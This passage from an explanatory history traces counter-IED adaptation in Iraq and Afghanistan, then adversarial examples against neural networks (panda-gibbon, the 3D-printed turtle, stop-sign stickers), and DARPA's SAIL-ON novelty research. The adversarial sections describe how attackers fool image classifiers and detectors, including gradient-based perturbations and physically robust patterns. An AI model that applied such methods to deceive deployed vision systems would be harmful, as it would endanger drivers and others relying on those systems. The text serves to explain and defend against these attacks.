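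The countermeasures may have helped even though the casualty rate stayed flat, because it would have risen without them if insurgents were improving their bombs all along. As a rough comparison, Trebbi and colleagues used the Afghan police, whose equipment hardly changed and whose casualties per explosion rose. Assuming coalition casualties would otherwise have risen at the same rate, they estimate that the spending prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. They put the cost at $80 billion or more, or about $94 million for each such attack. By the usual economic value of a life, that is a return of 10 to 15 percent. They call these figures conjectures, and the $80 billion may well include money for Iraq, since $50 billion went on armored vehicles for both wars. If it does, the return in Afghanistan was better than they estimate.

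People may have been the most adaptable part of the defense. Troops told Atkinson that the "Mark 1 Human Eyeball" found more bombs than any machine, and an Army scientist reported that soldiers who had grown up hunting and fishing were the best at it. About half of all casualties came in the first three months of a soldier's deployment, which suggests that soldiers had to learn what a particular road normally looked like before they could notice what was wrong with it.

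Moulton points out that attacks in Iraq did not begin to fall until the summer of 2007, although the US had spent $3.63 billion on countering IEDs in 2006. Neither jammers nor armor explains this decline, the biggest change in the numbers. It came during a surge of US troops, when Sunni tribesmen were also starting to work with the Americans against the insurgents. In Afghanistan, coalition casualties fell after Afghan forces took over the most exposed work, and IED attacks on those forces rose 124 percent in 2012. Shell concludes that the military was no more successful against IEDs than against the insurgency as a whole. That seems right about the wars, though armor and jammers were still worth having for a soldier in a particular vehicle.

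### The Red Queen model

The physicist Neil Johnson led a group, with funding from the Pentagon's counter-IED agency, that looked for a general law behind these exchanges. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, named their model after the chess queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. In the model, the insurgents are the Red Queen and the coalition is a slower Blue King.

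The model concerns fatal days, meaning days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. If the first two fatal days are τ_1 days apart, the gap before the nth later one is

τ_n = τ_1·n^(−b)

The exponent b measures escalation. If b is zero, the gap stays the same, and if b is negative, it grows. If τ_1 is 100 days and b is 0.5, the gap at n = 4 is 100 divided by the square root of 4, or 50 days. At n = 25 it is 20 days. Factories show a similar pattern as workers get faster with practice, which researchers in that field call a progress curve.

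Johnson and colleagues explain why b might be near 0.5 by imagining a coin toss after each fatal day. Heads moves the insurgents one step ahead, and tails moves them one step back. After n independent tosses, their typical distance from the start is √n steps. If insurgents produce fatal days at a rate proportional to their lead, the gap between fatal days is proportional to 1/√n, so b is 0.5. If the coalition doesn't respond, the lead grows at every step and b is 1. If it promptly cancels every advance, b is close to zero.

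The value of b varied widely between provinces, but it was higher where the first gap was longer. For deaths from all hostile causes in Afghanistan, the fitted line was b = 0.91·log10(τ_1) − 1.25, where τ_1 is the first gap in days. A first gap of 100 days gives b = 0.57, and one of 24 days gives roughly zero, or no escalation. For IED deaths alone, in Afghanistan and in Iraq before the surge, the values also spread around 0.5 but with more scatter, with a few provinces above 1 and others near zero. The *Science* version of the paper adds that insurgents pulled ahead less quickly with IEDs than with other attacks. The researchers took this to mean that the military "counteradapts to IEDs better than to other threats," according to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*.

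They also tried to predict fatal days from IEDs in Kandahar and Kabul. For each province, they fitted the line without that province's data, then used its first gap between fatal days to calculate the rest. The predictions were fairly close over several years. As the number of fatal days rose, they tended to come later than predicted, perhaps because the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

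The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that Johnson and colleagues' Afghan data covered only 440 fatal IED attacks, about 2 percent of at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that troops had found. For Iraq the share was about 1.4 percent. Johnson and colleagues left out nonfatal attacks because they happened almost daily, which left no gaps to measure. But this means that the model can't distinguish better bombs from more bombs, or from more troops on foot. The Monkey Cage also objects that the model omits civilians, whose support both sides were competing for, and that the researchers dismissed rival explanations after little more than a look at two charts.

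A blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, criticizes the *Science* paper for fitting curves without properly testing predictions on held-out data. That is a little harsh, given the Kandahar and Kabul exercise, but a few selected provinces are not much of a test. The straight-line relationship between b and τ_1 also needs care, because b is the slope of the fitted curve and τ_1 is the starting height of the same curve. An error that makes one too high tends to make the other too high, so fitting errors alone would produce some of the pattern.

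The most serious objection is that a different mechanism produces the same kind of curve. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) studied 910 groups over 40 years and also found that gaps between attacks shrink as a power of the number of attacks, with an exponent of about 1. It attributes this to growth. Attacks attract recruits, the recruits form new cells, and the cells work in parallel, so attacks come faster even if no cell learns anything. The paper's simulation has no opponent, so a shrinking gap is weak evidence of an arms race. Brian Tivnan, one of Johnson's co-authors, said in Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution* that the team would "stop short of identifying" causes and effects.

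The coin toss matters most for the choice between noise and novelty because it treats the enemy's choices as random steps. This makes adaptation a kind of noise and assumes that its average behavior is stable. For some Afghan provinces the average was stable enough to be useful. In Iraq the gaps between fatal attacks began to widen around the time of the surge, and the researchers had to leave the later data out of their main comparison. Even where the curve fits, it describes only the pace of fatal attacks, which may be enough for a commander planning hospital beds. It doesn't predict which assumption the enemy will break next, which an engineer designing a jammer needs to know.

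### From roadside bombs to "battlefield surprise"

The slow response worried the Pentagon's own advisers. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, spent the summer of 2010 studying how the military could adapt faster. In the board's report, *Enhancing Adaptability of U.S. Military Forces* (2011), the chairs wrote that adversaries "evolve in days, weeks, or months" while many Pentagon processes took decades. The study covered the whole military but used the "agile enemy" in Iraq and Afghanistan as a main example.

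The board thought changes in tactics were among the fastest responses, yet commanders' urgent requests were overwhelmingly for equipment. The Pentagon had set up more than 20 offices to buy equipment quickly, and the board wanted each service to have a single office with 20 to 50 experienced people. It recommended fielding equipment that met 60 to 80 percent of the need and improving it later, which was close to what Vines had asked for in 2002. Designers should build systems from modules with open interfaces, so that others could upgrade them when threats changed.

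Another recommendation, more directly relevant to AI, was to hold regular, realistic exercises in which a red team (a group playing the enemy) attacks the systems a force depends on, so that troops learn to operate when those systems are damaged or unreliable. The board proposed starting with computer networks and satellites. It could only advise, so its recommendations did not require anyone to test a particular weapon in a particular way.

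When the Pentagon created the Joint IED Defeat Organization in 2006, its mission was to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence." Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, a former director, said this meant making bombs so costly and risky that the enemy "would move on to something else." In 2012, congressional auditors found that the agency still had no strategic goals to measure its results against. By then it had produced counter-IED doctrine, training for all troops, laboratories that could be moved to a war zone and a new intelligence process for examining bombs and their parts, according to NDU Press (2016).

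The organization kept its original name until 2015. Its successor's mission, as War on the Rocks quotes it, was to help the military "prepare for and adapt to battlefield surprise." Shell calls this more modest, since it drops the expectation of a decisive victory over one weapon. In another way it is much more ambitious, because the agency has to prepare for threats nobody has described yet instead of looking for a known weapon. By then the Islamic State was already fitting grenades to hobby drones, an early sign of the faster contest over drones in the 2020s.

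DARPA's 2019 call for research on open-world novelty set a similar task for software, but its description of the problem does not mention IEDs, and the evidence shows only that the two efforts share a lesson. Shell's remedy was to move intelligence staff, engineers and testing closer to the fighting so that people could work out a response sooner, whereas DARPA wanted to know whether an AI system could notice a change and adjust by itself.

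## 2013 to 2018: researchers show that machine learning can be fooled on purpose

Insurgents in Iraq had to find out by trial and error which of the assumptions behind a jammer's design they could break. From 2013, researchers showed that an attacker can calculate the weak points of a neural network, the kind of software that was then becoming the standard for image recognition.

A neural network passes an image's pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic and produces a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the loss is low. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept the weights fixed and instead adjusted the image until the network gave a wrong label of their choice. If x is the image, r the change and f the network, they looked for the smallest r for which f(x + r)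 equals the chosen label, with every pixel still between black and white. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search.

The search by Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier, labeled a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.7 percent of the range from black to white. People could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. A network built to recognize cars also failed to recognize them in altered pictures. The researchers named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

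They also compared deliberately chosen changes with random noise, using small images of handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 (on a scale where black and white are 1 apart) reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits nearly unreadable to people, but the software still identified 51 percent of them correctly.

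Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on entirely different images. The rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair of networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that a single faint pattern could fool a network on most images, and that the same pattern often worked on other networks.

This worried military readers. A soldier checking the picture would see nothing wrong with it, and good results on noisy test images did not show that the network could withstand a deliberate attack. Keeping the network secret might not help much, since an enemy could design the attack on a different one. The enemy could also prepare a universal pattern before seeing the scene.

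### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a little algebra. Take the simplest possible detector, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results:

score = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

It reports a person if the score is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To hide a person, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then pushes the score down by ε times the size of its weight, so the total change is

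ε·(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. Some pixels push the score up and others push it down, so most of the effect cancels. The average change is zero, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is

ε·√(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²) = ε‖w‖₂

For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 100 and ‖w‖₂ is 1. With ε = 0.01, which is 1 percent of the range from black to white, the attacker moves the score by 1.0, while coin-toss noise typically moves it by 0.01. If a person in plain view scores 0.5, the attacker can bring the score down to −0.5. For noise to bring the score down even to zero, it would have to land 50 standard deviations from its average, which will practically never happen.

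The attacker's advantage in this example is a factor of 100, the square root of the number of pixels. With a million equally weighted pixels, it would be 1,000. The advantage is smaller if a few pixels carry most of the weight, and it disappears if the detector uses only one pixel. A detector that combines evidence from many pixels resists noise because random errors cancel, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the result in the same direction.

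A real network isn't a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave enough like one over short distances. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising each pixel would increase or decrease the loss, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it:

change = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its slope with respect to each pixel. This takes one quick calculation instead of a long search. In their famous example, a network called GoogLeNet labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, it answered "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

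In a less famous experiment, they compared training on random noise with training on examples designed to deceive the network. A network that reads handwritten digits got 89.4 percent of adversarial examples wrong. The changes here were much larger (ε = 0.25), but people could still read the digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2 percent for one kind of noise and 90.4 percent for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the rate to 17.9 percent. Random noise helped little because its changes mostly cancel out and so give the network little practice with the changes an attacker would choose. The 17.9 percent applies only to the attack used in training, however, and later attackers designed new attacks to beat particular defenses. When the improved network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

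Researchers still disagree about whether near-linear behavior is the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This result undermines the explanation for real networks, but the algebra is still correct for the simple detector, and the attack clearly works.

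In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a more general result that does not require the network to be linear. It concerns the boundary between two labels, which is the set of images on which the network is exactly undecided. An attacker who knows the network can change an image along the shortest path to this boundary. A change in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long to reach it, where d is the number of inputs, provided that the boundary is nearly flat. For the photo classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested, √d is about 400.

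They also covered attackers with partial control. If an attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest change that works is about √(d/m) times r*, the smallest that works with full control. With 1 percent of the directions, the change is only about ten times r*, which may still be too small for anyone to see. The parts of a scene an enemy can paint are not chosen at random, so the formula does not carry over exactly to camouflage, but it suggests that limited control is often enough.

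The formula fitted four real networks well. On average, the measured distances were 0 to 10 percent longer than predicted, for attackers who could use anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of the directions. There was less evidence from real networks for random noise, mainly one picture of a cauliflower that a network mistook for an artichoke. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the theory to other kinds of noise, and tests on image classifiers supported it.

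The networks in these experiments are long out of date, but the changes since then have mainly been in software and defenses. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still reports the same weakness.

### Turtles and stop signs

In all these experiments, the researchers edited image files. An enemy usually can't do that and has to change something in front of the camera instead. Early results suggested this would be difficult. Printed adversarial examples could fool a classifier through a phone camera held straight in front of them, but they often stopped working when the angle or distance changed. For a while, it seemed that ordinary variation in physical conditions might protect real systems.

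Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around this by including the noise in the calculation. Their method generates many versions of the altered object, seen from different distances and angles, in different light and with different camera noise. It then looks for one surface pattern that works well on average across all of them:

maximize the average of [log P(target label) − λ·(visible difference from the original)]

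Here P is the probability that the network gives the attacker's label, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change subtle.

To test the method on a real object, the researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a shell pattern slightly altered so that it would be classified as a rifle, a label they had picked at random. They photographed it from many viewpoints and ran 100 photographs through Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. It labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It classified an unaltered turtle correctly essentially every time. The method worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier labeled an espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10.

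The stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) became even better known. The researchers wanted changes that a passerby would ignore, so they designed black and white stickers to look like graffiti. They calculated which parts of the sign most influenced the classifier, then worked out a sticker pattern for those parts. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they included photographs of real signs as well as simulated views. They also penalized colors that a printer couldn't reproduce accurately.

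For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving tests, they attached a phone to a car, drove toward the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of video. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

| Altered object | Attackers' label | Success, stationary | Success, from a moving car |
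|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign covered by a subtly altered poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with stickers reading "love" and "hate" | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers, second classifier | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |
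| Microwave with a sticker (Inception-v3) | Phone | 90% | Not reported |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the stationary figures for the signs come from 15 photographs each and the microwave figure from ten. Eykholt and colleagues had also built both sign classifiers themselves and knew every weight, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the abstract stickers produced the intended label 70 percent of the time on one classifier and 60 percent on the other. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time, and any wrong answer about a stop sign may be dangerous for a driver.

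A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in the street scene before labeling it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that detectors of the time resisted these stickers. But by December 2017, Eykholt's team had adapted the method to fool a popular detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the pattern on the camera lens, so that an attacker would not have to touch the sign.

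Armies would be more interested in hiding vehicles from software that searches aerial images, which neither the turtle nor the stop sign experiment attempted. In the closest result, a simulation, Athalye and colleagues applied altered patterns to ten digital models, including a car and a taxi, with 20 target labels for each. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4 percent of the simulated views.

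Painting a real truck to fool a drone would be harder. From high up, the truck may cover only a few dozen pixels, so fine details of the pattern would disappear. The attacker probably wouldn't have the detector's weights. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions, and an army can't choose the height or angle from which a drone will view the truck. However, the truck's crew would only need the detector to give any wrong answer, which is easier to produce than a particular one. The published demonstrations did not show whether such patterns would work in battle.

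Eykholt and colleagues concluded that designers "should not rely on physical sources of noise as protection". Such noise, including changes in light, distance and angle, follows patterns that an attacker can learn and allow for.

### What the attacker knows and can change

Eykholt and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the whole network but can change only the surface of the sign. Assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change are called a threat model. They justified assuming full knowledge of the network by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's software. An enemy can't simply buy a missile's guidance system, but might recover one from a crash.

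The turtle and the stop sign are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false. In model theft, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. A copy makes evasion easier, because the attacker can develop an adversarial example on the copy and use it on the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues with the first effective attack of this kind on neural networks.

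In a white paper for the defense community, the digital rights group EFF listed adversarial examples, data poisoning and model stealing as attacks on machine learning. It urged militaries to hold back on using machine learning until researchers understood these attacks better and could defend against them. This advice was hard for militaries to follow because they expected their opponents to go ahead.

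### Is an adversarial example just a kind of noise?

Some of the best criticism came from researchers in the field. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They expect progress on one to help with the other, and recommend also testing any proposed defense on randomly corrupted images. If they are right, treating noise and deception as separate problems could be a mistake.

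The geometry of a flat boundary supports much of this. Suppose an image is a distance D from the boundary, and random noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and it also has a standard deviation of σ. If the network misreads 1 percent of noisy copies, D must be about 2.3σ. But in an image of 10,000 pixels, the total length of the noise is about 100σ, so an attacker who takes the shortest route needs a change about 43 times smaller than the noise. A network that makes even occasional mistakes under noise therefore almost certainly has adversarial examples nearby.

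But the same calculation shows why improving performance under noise is a slow way to protect a network from attack. If engineers reduce the error rate under noise from 1 percent to one in a million, errors become 10,000 times rarer, but D rises only from 2.3σ to about 4.8σ, so an attacker needs a change only about twice as large. A tester who counts errors would call the network nearly perfect, even though it would be little harder to attack. This fits the digit experiment, where training on noise did so little. Even if Ford and colleagues are right that the errors have a common cause, it still matters a great deal whether an opponent is choosing the input.

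Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that the field had defined the opponent too narrowly. Most papers on defenses assumed that an attacker makes a tiny change to a particular image. Real attackers can use any input that works, whether or not it resembles an original, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that these papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Goodfellow, who had helped make the panda famous, was a co-author.

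One reply is that small changes matter when a human is also watching. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti for this reason, and a military drone operator may well be looking at the same video as the software. Small changes are also a useful minimum test, because a network that fails when the attacker can do very little will not do better when the attacker can do more. These replies defend research on attacks better than research on defenses. An attack that succeeds with tiny changes proves that a weakness exists, but stopping such attacks may not stop ones that use larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticizing the defenses, and that criticism seems right.

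### What the Pentagon's advisers made of it

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) took opponents seriously, although its argument came mostly from computer security. The Board finished gathering information in August 2015, when adversarial examples were still a fairly new topic. It was particularly concerned about systems that keep learning after the military fields them. It warned that such abilities "open the door to adversary manipulation" because an enemy might "mis-train" the system by staging misleading situations, a form of data poisoning that requires no access to a computer.

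The Board recommended red teams at every stage of development, and wanted designers to consider false sensor signals as well as ordinary hacking. It also said that testing should include the "expected and predicted adversary capability", but this covers only attacks somebody has predicted. A red team is more useful here because its members can try things the designers did not think of. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* notes that the Board did not look at catastrophic failures in depth.

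JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, brought the panda example to the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The report reprinted the picture and explained how a small calculated change to it turned the label into "gibbon". JASON concluded that in such complicated systems "there will always be pockets which are misclassified". It wrote that mistakes of this type might be tolerable in some commercial products but were "likely intolerable in DoD systems".

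JASON's discussion treats the panda example mainly as evidence that neural networks make strange mistakes. It refers to an opponent only through the word "attackability", in a list of engineering qualities that also includes reliability and maintainability. But the example poses almost no reliability problem, because random noise of that size would almost never make a network label a panda as a gibbon, for the reasons Goodfellow and colleagues had given. The example is dangerous because someone may deliberately search for a change that does.

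JASON pointed out that the military could save effort by taking public image networks and retraining only the last few layers. But an opponent could download the same network and use it to design attacks. Since adversarial examples often carry over between networks, those attacks might also work on the military's retrained version. JASON's advice on testing was more useful against an enemy. It said that the Pentagon's tests would have to go "outside the boundary of expected behavior" to find weaknesses, as the Marines did.

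The concern had become more explicit by early 2019, when an AI study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center, called adversarial AI "very critical" to the Defense Department because opponents could disrupt AI systems and make them untrustworthy in operation. In the stop sign experiment, a person drove the car, and the researchers ran the phone's video through a classifier they had built. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced a research program on defenses called GARD, overstated the result by saying that the altered sign tricked machine learning "used by a self-driving car".

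## 2019: why DARPA described enemy surprise as novelty and not as noise

GARD dealt with opponents who try to deceive a machine-learning model. In the same year, DARPA started SAIL-ON to address the broader problem of AI systems meeting situations their designers did not allow for, whatever the cause. DARPA announced the program in February 2019 and issued the formal call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), on March 15.

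DARPA defined a novel situation as one that violates assumptions in an AI agent's model of its world. That world can be as small as a game of chess or the task of classifying pictures of cars. DARPA wrote that military operations typically involve novel situations, so military AI would have to notice them and still act effectively.

DARPA argued that existing methods cope badly with novelty, but the background section, where it made its case for the program, mentions neither noise nor an enemy. The February announcement mentions the enemy alongside changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. It comes closest to discussing noise in a remark by Ted Senator, the program manager, that machines do statistical reasoning well if they have enough data. Readers have to work out from DARPA's argument, with help from other papers, why enemy surprise should count as novelty and not as noise.

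### Chess with changed rules

Senator asked people to imagine that someone changed the rules of chess in the middle of a game. The board might get larger, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all the pawns instead of checkmating the king. The question was whether an AI system would notice the change and could work out what it was.

These changes leave very different amounts of evidence. A program built for 64 squares would probably crash on a larger board, which is at least a clear sign. A single diagonal rook move is enough to show that something is wrong, but not whether every rook now moves that way or whether rooks can still move in straight lines. The new objective may leave no trace until the opponent gives up a queen for a pawn, and a program could easily misclassify that as bad play.

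Senator said the system must recognize that the world has changed, characterize the change and adapt its response. Later papers from the program call these steps detect, characterize and accommodate. Senator's fourth step was to update the system's model of the world, so that it doesn't have to work out the new rook again in the next game.

The chess example doesn't quite fit war. A chess player can't change the rules, and an opponent's surprises, such as an unusual opening, stay within them. But many of the "rules" in a military system are only the designers' assumptions about how the enemy will behave, and the enemy can change them by behaving differently. NATO's anti-radar missiles, for example, relied on Serbian crews continuing to transmit, but the crews were free to stop.

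### The case against existing methods

DARPA went through the main approaches to AI and gave a short reason why each had failed to handle novelty.

| Approach | How it works | DARPA's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Apply if-then rules that engineers wrote with specialists | Brittle, and expensive to keep updating as the world changed |
| Case-based reasoning | Finds a similar past case and adapts its solution | In practice it found the case and skipped the adapting |
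| Transfer learning | Reuses what a model learned on one task for another | Engineers have to do it carefully before deployment, so it doesn't happen during use |
| Deep learning | Neural networks learn patterns from many examples | Highly sensitive to changes that people can't perceive |
| Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero (Go) and Libratus (poker) | Generate huge numbers of games to learn from | The inputs, outputs and rules never change |
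| Self-driving cars | Developers collect driving data and retrain the software | Needs many miles of driving that include the unforeseen events |

Most of these objections concern software that depends on a person to notice a change. Faced with the longer-range missile in the Navy researchers' simulation, an expert system would use the old range until an engineer rewrote the rule. Case-based software would find the most similar past mission and fly the same route again. A program that learns from simulated missions would need someone to put the new range into the simulator first. In each case, the agent would keep losing aircraft until someone noticed the change.

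DARPA objects to retraining partly because of this delay. In their retrospective on the program, Holder and colleagues write that developers of self-driving cars gather data from many vehicles and send out new versions, whereas an open-world agent has to recognize and adapt to the change by itself, in real time.

Military data is also scarce. Senator said it would not be practical to collect millions of self-driving miles for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile places, let alone for aircraft and ships. If an event happens once in a million miles, ten million miles of driving would contain about ten examples, but a military test program of 50,000 miles would probably contain none. Data from either would not include a trick that the enemy first used after the driving was done.

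DARPA gave more credit to open-set classification, in which software can recognize that an input belongs to none of its known classes. Such software could detect letters mixed in with pictures of digits, or animal species missing from its training images. But it was limited to well-defined tasks like these and did not handle changes in the environment, the task or the goals while the system was running.

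Some of this is too sweeping, because retraining does handle novelty, though late. The specialists who sent new jammer settings to Iraq were doing a human version of retraining, and their settings were still useful when they arrived late. The evidence about deep learning also fits the argument poorly. It comes from adversarial examples, which DARPA, much like JASON, treated as a sign of fragility without mentioning that they exist because somebody searched for them.

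### Three problems for a designer

Some mathematics makes the contrast with noise clearer, although DARPA did not present it this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote down two of the three relevant problems in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adding novelty as the third is a reconstruction.

With noise, the designer assumes that future inputs will come from the same fixed distribution D as the training data, and chooses the model's weights θ to

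minimize the average over D of L(θ, x, y)

where x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. Rare mistakes add little to the average, which is reasonable as long as nobody can make them less rare.

With a bounded attack, the designer also specifies a set S of changes that an attacker may make, such as moving every pixel by at most some amount. The task is now to

minimize the average over D of [the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any change δ in S]

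The attacker picks the worst change in the set S, and the designer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald. Such problems are appealing because a loss close to zero guarantees that no change in S will fool the model, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

The guarantee covers only changes within S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits even when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it got more than 89 percent right against their strongest attacks. Gilmer and colleagues then changed only the background pixels, by any amount. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which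 required no knowledge of the network and typically produced an error within six tries.

With novelty, the designer has no set S. One way to write the aim is to

minimize the total loss from time c onward, after the world changes from W to W′

where the designer knows neither c nor W′. Nobody can solve this in advance. If W′ could be anything at all, it could be a world that punishes whatever the system has learned to do. So part of the work has to move to the period after deployment. The system must notice that c has passed, find out enough about W′, and change what it does, which is the sequence Senator described.

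| | Noise | Bounded attack | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer has in advance | Examples from the distribution | A list or limit of possible changes | A model of the world that may turn out wrong |
| What the designer tries to reduce | Average loss | Worst loss within the limit | Loss after the change |
| When the main work takes place | Before deployment | Before deployment | After the change |
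| How it goes wrong | Inputs start coming from somewhere else | The attacker goes past the limit | The system misses the change or misreads it |

A mission planner might face all three. Missile ranges vary a little around 50 km, so the planner keeps a small margin. If intelligence puts the maximum at 60 km, it can assume every launcher reaches that far and accept longer routes. Neither margin helps much if the launchers, which have always stayed in one place, start to move.

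### A detector that scores 95 percent

An enemy can ruin a detector's average score by having everyone crawl past it, and a larger example shows why more data doesn't prevent this. That example is also a reconstruction, because DARPA based its published argument on scarce data and changing rules, not on averages.

Suppose a detector has to find people in 20 equally common conditions, such as daylight, rain and dusk. It finds everyone in 19 of them but nobody in thick smoke, so its score is 95 percent. An opponent who discovers this weakness and has enough smoke grenades can reduce the score to zero.

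The opponent needs to find the condition in which the system fails and be able to impose it. Finding it may be easy, since trying the conditions one at a time in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average and never more than 20. Gilmer and colleagues describe a method that requires even less effort, the "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes the system will get an ordinary input wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because each made some mistakes on ordinary test images. Imposing the condition is often harder, because an army can produce smoke but has to wait for snow.

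More test data won't reveal the danger if testers look only at the average, because a larger test only measures the same 95 percent more precisely. The score would typically be off by about two percentage points either way with 100 test images, and by about 0.2 points with 10,000.

More training data may help if the detector fails only because it was trained on too few images with smoke, but it won't help if the camera can't see through smoke at all. Training to improve the average can also favor leaving the gap open. Suppose engineers have a second version of the detector that finds 90 percent of people in smoke and 95 percent in each of the other conditions. Its average is 94.75 percent, a quarter of a point lower than the first version's. Selecting by average alone would therefore favor the first version, which finds nobody in smoke.

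How much this matters depends on how often an opponent is present. Goodfellow, in a dissenting passage of the paper with Gilmer, argues that assuming an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming one is always present is usually too pessimistic. In a comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. For the two detectors, suppose an opponent imposes the worst condition in a fraction p of engagements. The first version then scores 95(1 − p), and the second scores 94.75(1 − p) + 90p. The second is better once p is above about 0.3 percent, or one engagement in 360. The first version might be reasonable for a shop that counts its customers, but an army should use the second.

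Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues directly tested the effect of more data on software agents in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026). They gave language models tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer, then made altered versions that broke an assumption behind a solution that had worked, for instance by making a folder read-only. Training a small model on 8,000 ordinary tasks with one common method raised its success rate on other ordinary tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but on altered tasks only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, the model succeeded on 27.6 percent of new altered tasks and did about as well as before on ordinary ones.

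This supports DARPA's doubts about collecting more data from an unchanging world. It also suggests that DARPA dismissed training too quickly, because training on some changes helped the model handle others it had not seen. However, the same software produced both the altered tasks and the test, and an enemy's changes would not come from that software.

The 20-condition problem is fairly easy to solve. Testers can report a separate score for each condition, and engineers can then add a thermal camera for smoke. The worst score replaces the average, and the problem is bounded because the list of conditions is known. The opponent then has a reason to look for a twenty-first condition, much as insurgents looked for triggers that the jammers did not cover. The best argument for treating enemy surprise as novelty is that testers cannot predict from the 20 scores how the detector will perform in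 that new condition.

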